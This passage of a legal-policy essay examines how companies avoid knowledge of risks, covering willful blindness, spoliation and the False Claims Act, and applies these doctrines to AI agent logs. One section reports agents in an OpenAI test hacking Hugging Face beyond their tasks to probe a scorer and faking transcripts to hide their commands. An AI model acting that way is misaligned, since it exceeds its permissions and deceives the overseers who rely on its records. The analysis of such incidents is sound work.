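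Viscusi ran an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They imposed greater sanctions on a company that had analysed a risk before accepting it than on one that had not, even when the analysis was sound and followed the method government regulators use. Viscusi argues that liability should depend on the safety decision itself, and that punishing the analysis discourages companies from thinking carefully. The experiment was a survey, so it left out much of a trial, including the defence lawyer, the judge's instructions and the jurors' deliberations. The Malibu and Chrysler awards also show that judges correct some jury decisions, though only after years of expense and bad publicity.

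An agent record is less likely to anger a jury than a memo that puts a price on lives. What somebody writes after reading the record is more dangerous to the company. Suppose the meal maker's purchasing manager sees that the agent has dropped testing clauses, calculates that a human check on contract changes would cost $30,000 a year, and decides against it. Based on Viscusi's results, a jury might punish this company more than one that never did the calculation.

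### General Motors and the ignition switch

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that carmakers learned to avoid studying the cost and risk of safety features. In the 1970s and 1980s, all the major US manufacturers carried out detailed studies of this kind. Juries and newspapers then attacked them for it, most famously over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. By 2014, when GM recalled millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip and cut the engine, the company appeared to have stopped doing such studies. The 315-page report that GM commissioned on the recall mentions no safety study of the switch or of anything else.

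GM's culture discouraged people from raising defects, and the company told officials to avoid the word "defect". At safety meetings, managers folded their arms and pointed at one another, a gesture known as the "GM salute". In the "GM nod", everyone agreed that action was needed, knowing that no one would take it.

This fits Viscusi's explanation but doesn't establish it. Managers who fear for their budgets or careers avoid responsibility even in industries where juries have never punished a company for studying risks. Banning the word "defect" mainly keeps it out of documents, and engineers may still know that the switch is faulty. Poor records also hindered GM's investigators. According to the commissioned report, an engineer approved a redesigned switch in 2006 without giving it a new part number, which hid the change from colleagues trying to work out why only older cars were failing.

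GM's ignorance cost it little at first. The US road safety regulator fined it $35 million, the maximum, for failing to report a defect that had caused 13 documented deaths, or about $2.7 million per death. Viscusi points out that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.1 million when it set safety rules, which would put the value of preventing 13 deaths at $118 million. But GM later paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case, and its compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths, so if its ignorance was a strategy, it failed badly. Companies whose ignorance worked are unlikely to be the subject of a 315-page report, so cases like this one don't show how often ignorance is profitable.

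### Lawyers and research findings

After a data breach, a US company often has its outside lawyer hire the technical investigators. Rules that protect lawyers' advice and their preparation for lawsuits may then keep the investigators' findings from anyone who sues the company. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in breach response for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit who inside the company may see the findings, and sometimes ask for no written report.

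Court decisions encouraged this caution. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on the bank's data breach, partly because the bank had already hired the same firm for ordinary security work and had circulated the report widely. The ruling gave other companies' lawyers a reason to write down and share less, even though security staff need that information to repair the system. In these cases, the hacked company still has its server logs but lacks a document that explains them.

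The accusations against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are more disputed. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on children who use virtual reality. They alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies, and that these controls tightened after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on teenagers in 2021. One researcher said that a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother. Meta replied that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division concerned. The number of approved studies doesn't show what lawyers removed from them or which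 other studies they blocked.

Court filings by US school districts described an abandoned Meta project from 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts allege that Meta buried the result. Meta says it stopped the work because the method was flawed. Both explanations are possible, since weak studies are common and companies have more reason to look for flaws in studies whose results they dislike.

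### The evidence on AI companies

The claim that deployers limit agent logs for fear of lawsuits is inferred from cases like these and from legal advice. US law firms commonly warn clients that AI meeting assistants produce transcripts an opponent can demand in court, and advise them to restrict recording or delete transcripts early. The same advice would apply to an agent's transcripts. A company that followed it could truthfully cite privacy as well, so proof of the legal motive would probably have to come from a whistleblower or internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit.

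Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accuse AI companies of withholding evidence about risk. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the chatbot's behaviour. This shows that Microsoft kept its findings to itself, but it may have studied the incident thoroughly in private. The example is therefore weak evidence for the stronger claim that companies prevent documentation from being written.

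In one recent case, outsiders saw an unusually full record of agents' activity. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their raw reasoning, and on a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on a message board they had built. Nobody had designed the board as a log, and it survived because it was in the cache of a server that supplied the agents with software packages.

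The records corrected the public account of the attack. On August 4, before METR published, a group of state attorneys general wrote in a letter that the intrusion was intended to steal an answer key (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). METR concluded that the roughly 700 agents who took part were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. It also found that agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The agents' actions alone would have been poor evidence of their motive or of this recognition. The meal maker could not make such findings about its purchasing agent, because it would receive at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

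Even this record missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only after METR pointed out the limits of the first ones. Some agents also tampered with their transcripts because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. They found a way to run one command while the transcript displayed another. METR identified such substitutions, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

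OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30, with some others paraphrased. METR states that no unexplained redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. In a footnote, it admits that worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. This is the most direct evidence here that fear of exposure shapes what outsiders learn about AI agents, and it shows that the pressure affected the investigator as well as the company.

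Park, writing for the news site Forkast, described the attorneys general's letter as a formal demand that OpenAI preserve evidence. The letter also cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice the hacking for a week. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

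It is unclear whether California's complaint uses METR's findings. The findings would be more useful for proving what the agents did than for proving that OpenAI should have expected it. METR's investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts it read date from July 7 or later. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, which would be better evidence of foreseeability. Even so, another developer's lawyer could see that a lawsuit in November followed a voluntary report in August, and advise against inviting outside investigators.

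### Other reasons for thin records

Apart from the risk of lawsuits, one reason for deployers to keep few records is the cost of reading them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI services in its study of 1,300 long transcripts, though OpenAI supplied them free and part of that went to experiments. Its staff still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Few companies will face that many long transcripts at once, but a deployer whose agents run all day could reasonably decide that reading everything would cost more than the accidents it prevented.

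Privacy and security are also good reasons to delete records, as they are for zero data retention, but they justify deleting some parts of the agent record much more than others. The software version, the agent's permissions and the time of a manager's approval reveal little about customers. Privacy concerns would explain why a meal maker deletes the supplier's emails after 30 days but keeps these details for years, but would only partly explain why it deletes everything on the same day.

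Neglect is probably the most common reason AI deployers don't keep records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Most of the others are presumably not far enough along to have a legal strategy for their logs. This is consistent with Exley and Kessler's finding that most information avoidance has little to do with protecting one's image.

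An outsider could separate these motives roughly as Chan did, by looking for cases where only the risk of embarrassment changes. If a company shortened its retention period a week after a customer complained, while its storage costs and privacy obligations stayed the same, the complaint would be the most likely cause. Another sign would be a company saving logs that show a manager's careful approval but deleting logs that show nobody checked.

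The right remedy depends on why a company lacks records. A company that has neglected its logs might start keeping them if the software recorded more by default, or if its insurer asked. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would give a hacked company's lawyers a financial reason to let investigators write one. But a victim might also be able to obtain the report, so a company that avoids records on purpose would weigh the insurance payment against the damages the report could help prove.

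## Willful blindness: when avoiding knowledge counts as knowing

A company that deliberately avoids keeping agent records is betting that no court will punish it for something it did not know. Long before AI, judges responded to the same bet with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoided confirming a probable fact as having known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the leading US Supreme Court case, Justice Samuel Alito traced the doctrine to English decisions of the 1860s and quoted an American judge who told a jury in 1882 that nobody may "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance.

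### From Jewell to Global-Tech

The best-known criminal case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in Tijuana offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. Jewell denied knowing about the drugs, though there was evidence that he knew about the compartment. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld his conviction for crimes that required knowledge.

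The judges drew on the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many states have copied in part. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, objects to calling this a willful-blindness rule because it does not require that the person avoided learning the fact. The Code does not define "high probability". Simons infers that it means more than 50%, because the Code requires awareness of only a "substantial" risk for recklessness, a less culpable state of mind.

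The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the fact was false, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

Global-Tech was a civil case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to companies that sold them in the United States.

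The Supreme Court decided that a company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that their acts infringe, and that willful blindness counts as knowledge. It set two requirements:

1. The defendant personally thought it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to avoid finding out.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices held that this test was too weak, because a known risk may be small and a company can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost, because its chief executive held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The justices also could think of no reason to mislead the lawyer except to let the company later deny knowing about the patent.

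Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, had also dissented in Jewell as an appeals judge 35 years earlier. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute because two states of mind seem equally bad. He also thought the doctrine might be unnecessary, since a jury could treat Pentalpha's behaviour as evidence that it actually knew.

### Three purchasing departments

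Suppose the meal maker also supplies federal hospitals. With each invoice it certifies that the contract for every spice in that delivery requires a peanut test on each batch. The agent removes the testing clause from the cumin contract, so the next certificate is false. It is a crime to submit a claim to the US government that one knows is false. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the prosecutor will look at what the purchasing manager knew.

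If the meal maker never turned logging on, it probably does not meet the Global-Tech test. Nobody there believed that the clause had probably been removed, and leaving a default setting alone is hardly a deliberate action to avoid finding out. The missing log may not be the relevant omission, because the manager could have learned the truth by opening the contract. If the supplier had rung to ask why the testing clause had disappeared, and the manager had told staff not to open the file, that would be much closer to willful blindness, whatever the logging settings.

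The case is strongest against a deployer that switched its logs off after a warning. Imagine that in spring an alert told the manager that the agent had dropped the testing clause from two of the last three spice contracts it edited. The manager turned off both the alerts and the logging and let the agent carry on. The alert is evidence of the belief, and changing the settings is a deliberate action. The result could still turn on details:

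- Two failures in 400 edits would not make a failure in any particular contract probable.
- If an engineer had changed the agent's instructions and the manager honestly thought this had solved the problem, the manager did not believe the fact was probable.
- If the logs had been leaking suppliers' bank details, switching them off had another purpose.

Courts disagree about how much a defendant's reason for staying ignorant matters. In the Ninth Circuit, the government does not have to prove that the defendant stayed ignorant to have a defence against prosecution. Simons finds that the First and Eleventh Circuits appear to require such a motive. Read literally, Global-Tech's two requirements would also cover people who had good reasons not to look, such as a driver on a motorway who suspects there are drugs in the car but can't safely stop. Simons would at least require that the choice to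 stay ignorant was blameworthy. A deployer that turns off logs to protect its customers' privacy would benefit from that rule, but only if it could show that privacy was the real reason.

A deployer that stores logs and never reads them is probably negligent, but it has only been indifferent, and Global-Tech treats indifference as insufficient for willful blindness. The Seventh Circuit has at times allowed a conviction where the defendant avoided the truth only mentally, by suppressing normal curiosity, but it warned in a 2019 case that the law does not require every defendant to be as inquisitive as Curious George. If the manager had written to staff, "Please don't open the agent logs before the hospital audit," that would be a deliberate step to avoid knowledge.

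Everyone who uses AI agents suspects that they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the meal maker's agent edits 2,000 contracts a year and wrongly removes a safety clause from six of them. A manager who knows these figures can be almost certain that some contract is faulty, but the chance that any particular one is faulty is only 0.3%. If the crime depends on the cumin contract, the manager is far from believing it highly probable that this contract is faulty. If the company instead certifies every year that all its contracts contain the clause, the same general suspicion makes it very probable that the certificate is false, so the manager can come close to knowing that it is.

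A general suspicion is weak evidence where the law requires knowledge of a particular wrong. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) consider a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent then sends out other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this general instruction is no evidence that the user knew of the copying or was willfully blind to it.

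### Where the law still requires knowledge

The customer who ate the peanut does not need to prove willful blindness, because constructive knowledge is enough for negligence. Some crimes require even less. Under US food law, shipping mislabelled food is a misdemeanour even if the company did not know about the mistake, and a felony if it intended to defraud or mislead.

| What the other side must prove about the deployer's state of mind | Example | Does ignorance help the deployer? |
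|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Misdemeanour of shipping mislabelled food | No |
| It should have known | Negligence | Only if a careful company would not have known either |
| It consciously disregarded a serious risk | Reckless homicide; punitive damages in many states | Only if it was unaware of the risk |
| It knew the fact | Many federal crimes | Yes, unless it was willfully blind |
| It meant to help someone else's wrong succeed | Aiding and abetting | Usually, and even knowledge may not be enough |

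Recklessness is often easier to prove than willful blindness, because prosecutors need to show only that the defendant was aware of the danger, not that they avoided learning more. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes a California case in which two large dogs killed a neighbour. One of the owners had kept walking the dogs unmuzzled despite about 30 earlier incidents and several warnings, and a jury convicted that owner of murder. On appeal, the state's highest court explained that the murder charge required awareness of endangering another person's life. A deployer that kept using an agent after repeated dangerous failures could face the same kind of argument. Prosecutors are cautious, though. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, they charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company.

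Punitive damages also depend on awareness of danger. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio explained in one case that, under Ohio law, a plaintiff who can't show hatred, ill will or revenge must show conscious disregard of a great probability of substantial harm. A company that never logged its agent can argue convincingly that it was unaware of the danger, but one that switched off the logs after a warning can't. In the economic model above, the risk of punitive damages made records worth keeping once victims could prove knowledge without them about 14% of the time. Willful blindness might let victims reach that rate against companies that received warnings, but probably not against those that never looked.

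### The False Claims Act

The government could also sue the meal maker over its hospital invoices under the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets it recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so an employee who saw the manager switch off the logs would have a financial reason to report it.

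The Act applies to anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim, which the Supreme Court explained in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally not checking. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway. Neither requires a high probability of falsity, so the meal maker would face a much greater risk of liability under the Act than under *Global-Tech*. A manager who knew that the agent sometimes dropped safety clauses but kept signing certificates without reading its logs could well be reckless.

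In SuperValu, pharmacies that had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes reported their higher retail prices, although they had sold many drugs at a discount. A lower court had ruled that they could not have acted knowingly if their claims fitted a reasonable reading of that phrase, even if they believed the claims were false. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, holding that the test is what the defendant actually thought when it submitted the claim. It left open whether a company could also be reckless by missing a risk so obvious that it should have noticed.

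The ruling makes internal records more important to both sides. A lawyer can no longer defend a company merely by inventing a reasonable interpretation afterwards. But the government has to find evidence of what employees believed, and that evidence is usually in emails, alerts and notes. A company that writes down nothing, including its doubts about an agent, makes the government's case harder, but it also loses the best proof that it made an honest mistake.

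### Did Cox v. Sony make knowledge irrelevant?

A supplier of AI services may worry about what its customers do with them. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a copyright suit against an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an anti-piracy company acting for Sony and other music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to illegal copying. Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions, but it ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

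The Court reversed. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose, which can be proved only by showing that it encouraged infringement or that its service has no other substantial use. Many lower courts had held a company liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected that test.

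If knowledge isn't enough to make a provider liable, willful blindness, which is only a substitute for knowledge, can't be enough either. This removes one reason for strategic ignorance, since a provider in Cox's position risks little by reading the infringement notices it receives. But it also has less reason to act on them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, warned that Cox was now free to abandon its warning system. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbor if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider that faces no liability has little use for one.

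Sotomayor would have kept the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting. But she concluded that Cox could not have intended to help particular infringers, because the notices identified only a connection and Cox had no way to know who in a household or college dormitory was using it. The drawback is that, under this reasoning, a provider could make itself safer by designing its service so that it could not tell users apart.

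The decision is about helping someone else infringe copyright. It did not overrule Global-Tech, so knowledge still matters for inducing patent infringement, and it does not affect fraud or the False Claims Act. It also does little to help a deployer sued over its own agent. If the purchasing agent copied a competitor's photographs into a brochure, the meal maker could not simply claim to have supplied a service that somebody else misused. Cox is more useful to the developers and software vendors who sell general-purpose agents.

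### What a company knows

In a large company, there may be no single person who knows enough to commit the crime. The accounts clerk knows that the invoice includes a certificate, and the quality manager knows what the certificate promises, but only the agent's log shows that the clause is missing.

The broadest answer to this problem comes from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and an appeals court approved the instruction. Later courts have been wary of adding up innocent pieces of knowledge. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this approach under the False Claims Act, partly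 because it would punish companies for what they should have pieced together.

Even the Bank of New England approach adds up only what people know. Whether courts should also count unread logs is unsettled. If they did, the doctrine would discourage logging, because each stored transcript would add to what the company legally knows, while a company with no logs would legally know only what its staff had noticed.

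Company law instead requires directors to make sure that information reaches them. In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable system for reporting legal problems. They can be personally liable if they set up no system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to prove bad faith and not just poor judgement.

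In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that had sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, killing three people. Managers had received reports of positive tests in the years before the outbreak, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report such problems. The court reasoned that food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. Similar reasoning could apply to the directors of a packaged-meal company that lets AI agents edit its allergen clauses.

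This duty punishes ignorance itself, so it usefully complements willful blindness, but it has two limits. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the person in intensive care. A board could also meet the duty with regular summaries from managers, without anyone keeping the transcripts on which those summaries should be based.

### Measuring knowledge by the cost of a search

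Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure what a company knows by how cheaply and reliably it could find out. Each way of finding a fact, such as a keyword search or an AI system that reads documents, receives a score:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + search time / reference time)

The reference time reflects how long a search may reasonably take in the circumstances. The company's score for a fact is the highest score of any method available to it. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score exceeds a threshold that depends on the legal context.

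Suppose the fact in question is that the agent dropped testing clauses twice in the spring. If an AI tool could find this in the logs in six minutes with a 5% error rate, and the reference time is one hour, the score is 0.86. If staff would have to read the logs for 200 hours to find it, with the same error rate, the score is below 0.01. The score captures how "nobody had time to read it" becomes a weaker excuse as searching gets faster, which courts will have to face. The cost of METR's transcript study suggests that, for now, the excuse sometimes holds.

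The result depends heavily on choices such as the reference time and the threshold. With a reference time of six minutes instead of an hour, the AI search scores 0.48, which would reverse the verdict at a threshold of 0.7. Perrier's own test is a small simulation with 62 invented documents and two imaginary companies, so it can't show which thresholds a court should use.

Perrier's account of willful blindness also puts too much weight on cost. A search can be cheap even if nobody has reason to run it, but Global-Tech requires a belief that the fact is probably true. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator tells a financial firm that certain transaction patterns suggest sanctions evasion. A query could find them in seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next audit. The regulator's notice and the manager's order would already go a long way towards satisfying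 Global-Tech. The low cost adds evidence of motive, because the firm can't plausibly say it was saving money.

A more serious difficulty is that the score rewards companies for keeping no records. If there is no log, no search can find the spring incidents, and the score is close to zero. A company with well-organised logs scores highest and so faces the greatest legal risk. Perrier partly answers this with a second measure, the weighted share of legally important facts that a company can discover. A low share would be evidence that the company's information systems are inadequate, but Perrier treats this as a sign of negligence or constructive knowledge. A company with no logs might therefore still escape liability where the law requires actual knowledge or willful blindness.

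### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as knowing?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by claiming that a willfully blind person is as blameworthy as one who knows. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2017) argues that this is true only in some cases, and he rejects the broad version of the claim that many courts have adopted. One of his examples, which Simons discusses, is a drug company that decides not to study a possible danger to a few patients because the delay would deny many others a valuable treatment. The decision may be wrong, but it is nearly justified, and the company is less blameworthy than one that sells the drug knowing that it will seriously harm those few. Sarch would require proof that the defendant suspected the truth and breached a duty to find out before acting.

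Simons has suggested another test, which is whether the person would have gone ahead even with the knowledge. Jewell very likely would have driven the car even if he had seen the marijuana. But the meal maker's purchasing manager would almost certainly have put the peanut clause back after reading that it was gone, and a company may avoid its logs because it would feel obliged to act on them. On this test, most deployers that avoid records are less blameworthy than those that know of a danger and do nothing, even if the customer's injury is the same.

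Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that if courts treat willful ignorance as knowledge because the two are equally blameworthy, they should also treat some kinds of extreme recklessness as knowledge, even when nobody deliberately avoided the truth. A company that let an agent control hospital drug doses without ever considering how to check it might be an example. Widening the doctrine this way would close much of the gap for deployers that never turned logging on, but it would also give juries a very flexible standard in criminal cases. Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but already thinks courts should narrow or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately.

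Legislatures can avoid part of this dispute by defining knowledge themselves. Minnesota's law on environmental crimes lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person took affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information. A similar clause for AI agents would answer Kennedy's objection that judges were rewriting statutes. It would cover the manager who switched off the logs after the warning, but not the company that never switched them on. Under Sarch's approach, that company's blame would depend on whether it had a duty to find out what its agent was doing, and a law requiring it to keep records could create that duty.

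## Spoliation: penalties for losing evidence

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. A company that destroys evidence can lose a case without anyone proving what it knew. In a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy had taken a jewel he found to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Because the goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting, an early example of an adverse inference.

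In the economic model above, the prospect of an adverse inference could make keeping records the cheaper choice. Spoliation law can have that effect only if the deployer faces a real risk of the inference, and a deployer that never kept logs faces very little risk.

### When the duty begins

A US company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit or a government investigation. According to Perkins Coie (2021), a law firm, the spoliation inquiry ends if the company could not have anticipated either when it lost the data. A vague complaint may not be enough to trigger the duty. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the legal journal Judicature, cites a court that required more than an "equivocal statement of discontent". A company that plans to sue has the duty as soon as it decides to go ahead.

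The duty covers any material the company knows, or should know, may be relevant to the claims or defences. The company must also suspend any routine deletion that would destroy this material, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. If the hospital rang the meal maker to report a peanut reaction, the company would probably have to save the supplier contract, the emails, any agent logs it still had and the remaining cumin.

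But the duty to preserve evidence generally covers only evidence that exists. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the 2015 federal rule on lost electronic data left the existing judge-made duty in place without creating a new one. That duty does not require anyone to make a record, and a meal maker whose agent software never stored its transcripts has not destroyed any evidence.

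Data that exists only briefly is a harder case. In 2006, film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search engine for shared files, which kept its servers' logging switched off. The next year, a federal magistrate judge in Los Angeles ordered it to start saving data about its visitors. She reasoned that the data already existed in the servers' memory, so the company would be keeping data, not creating it. She did not penalise the company for failing to save it earlier. An agent's transcript also passes through a computer's memory, so a judge could use the same reasoning to make a deployer log its agents during a lawsuit. Those logs would start too late to show what the purchasing agent read on the night it edited the contract.

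### Rule 37(e) as a series of questions

Since December 2015, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed what federal courts may do when a party loses electronic information. A judge can apply its parts in order.

| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should the party have preserved the data because it anticipated a lawsuit or was already in one? | No penalty | Go on |
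| Did the party lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps? | No penalty | Go on |
| Is the data impossible to restore or replace through further discovery? | No penalty | Go on |
| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | No penalty | The judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data in the lawsuit? | Only the curative measures above | The judge may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party |

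A finding of intent normally lets the judge presume harm, although the other side may rebut the presumption.

Reasonable steps to preserve evidence need not be perfect, and what counts as reasonable depends on what is at stake. One court excused a company that lost a computer's browsing history during a routine replacement. The third question, whether the lost evidence can be replaced, often matters more when an AI agent is involved, because copies of its work are scattered. If the meal maker lost its purchasing agent's emails, copies in the supplier's mailbox could replace them. But there might be no other copy of the web page as the agent saw it, or of the agent's instructions that night.

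Curative measures vary widely. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes judges who made a party pay the other side's legal costs, barred testimony about a missing stretch of video, or let the jury hear how the data had disappeared. The measures were severe in *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, where an executive had deleted emails and urged others to do the same. The judge fined Plantronics $3 million and told jurors they could presume the lost emails would have hurt the company. The jury still decided for Plantronics, although an appeals court later ordered a new trial for an unrelated reason. An adverse inference therefore raises the victim's chance of winning but falls far short of guaranteeing it.

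### Why carelessness is not enough

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about how blameworthy a party had to be to face an adverse inference for losing evidence. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, allowed one for mere negligence in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), and several other circuits agreed. The 2015 rule rejected that approach.

Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, explains that jurors may infer that missing evidence was unfavorable because people do not usually hide evidence that helps them. Someone who loses a file by accident, however, might just as easily have lost one that helped their case. The committee that drafted the rule also worried that companies were storing far more data than their lawsuits needed because they feared harsh penalties.

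This argument is sound about what a missing record proves, but it doesn't settle who should bear the loss. When a careless deployer loses its logs, the injured customer suffers for it unless the judge can cure the harm some other way. Allman, a former corporate general counsel, was among the lawyers who pressed for the new rule, which suits companies that hold a lot of data.

Courts usually have to infer intent from circumstances, such as when the data was deleted, what survived and whether the company can explain the loss. In *Skanska v. Bagelheads* (2023), a construction company made no effort to preserve its employees' phone data until at least seven months after it had put a litigation hold in place. An appeals court upheld a finding of intent because the company could not convincingly explain this as anything other than bad faith. In *Moody v. CSX* (2017), the judge inferred intent from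 a railway's "stunningly derelict" handling of data from a train's event recorder after an accident. A court can therefore find that an AI deployer acted on purpose because it did nothing for a long time, although another judge found no intent where inattention was just as likely.

State courts, which hear many personal injury cases, have their own rules. New York's highest court held in 2015 that even negligent destruction can justify an adverse inference if the victim shows that the evidence was relevant. A customer suing the meal maker in New York state court would be more likely to get the inference than one suing in federal court.

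### Google's disappearing chats

Google automatically deleted one-to-one messages on its internal Google Chat service after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. After Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its Android app store in August 2020, Google told the employees concerned to save relevant messages but left the choice to each of them. According to *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, Google did not turn on saving for all of them or monitor whether they were saving what they should.

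Google's lawyers argued that these were reasonable steps. Filings collected in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* show that they also argued the plaintiffs had lost nothing important, since they already had a massive collection of emails, contracts and presentations. Judge James Donato of the federal court in San Francisco disagreed in March 2023. His findings, excerpted in eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023), describe training called "Communicate with Care" and employees who worried in messages about the risks of preserving chats. He concluded that Google had intended to keep evidence from the other side, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Court Order Sanctioning Google for Destroying Evidence* (2023).

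Courthouse News quoted Donato as saying that Google had been free to choose any retention period. He faulted what it did after the lawsuits began. Google had to pay some of the plaintiffs' legal costs, and Donato later told the Epic jury that it could infer the lost chats would have hurt Google. Allman reports that he chose this instruction over ending the case in the plaintiffs' favour because he did not want lost chats to decide an antitrust dispute. The jury found for Epic in December 2023. Nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed, since Epic had plenty of other evidence.

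The US government complained about the same deletions in two cases of its own, and neither judge penalised Google for them. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, D.C., found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He declined to impose sanctions because they would not have changed his conclusions, but he warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so at its own peril. He was also taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. She wrote that Google's disregard of the evidence rules might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need an adverse inference to find it liable.

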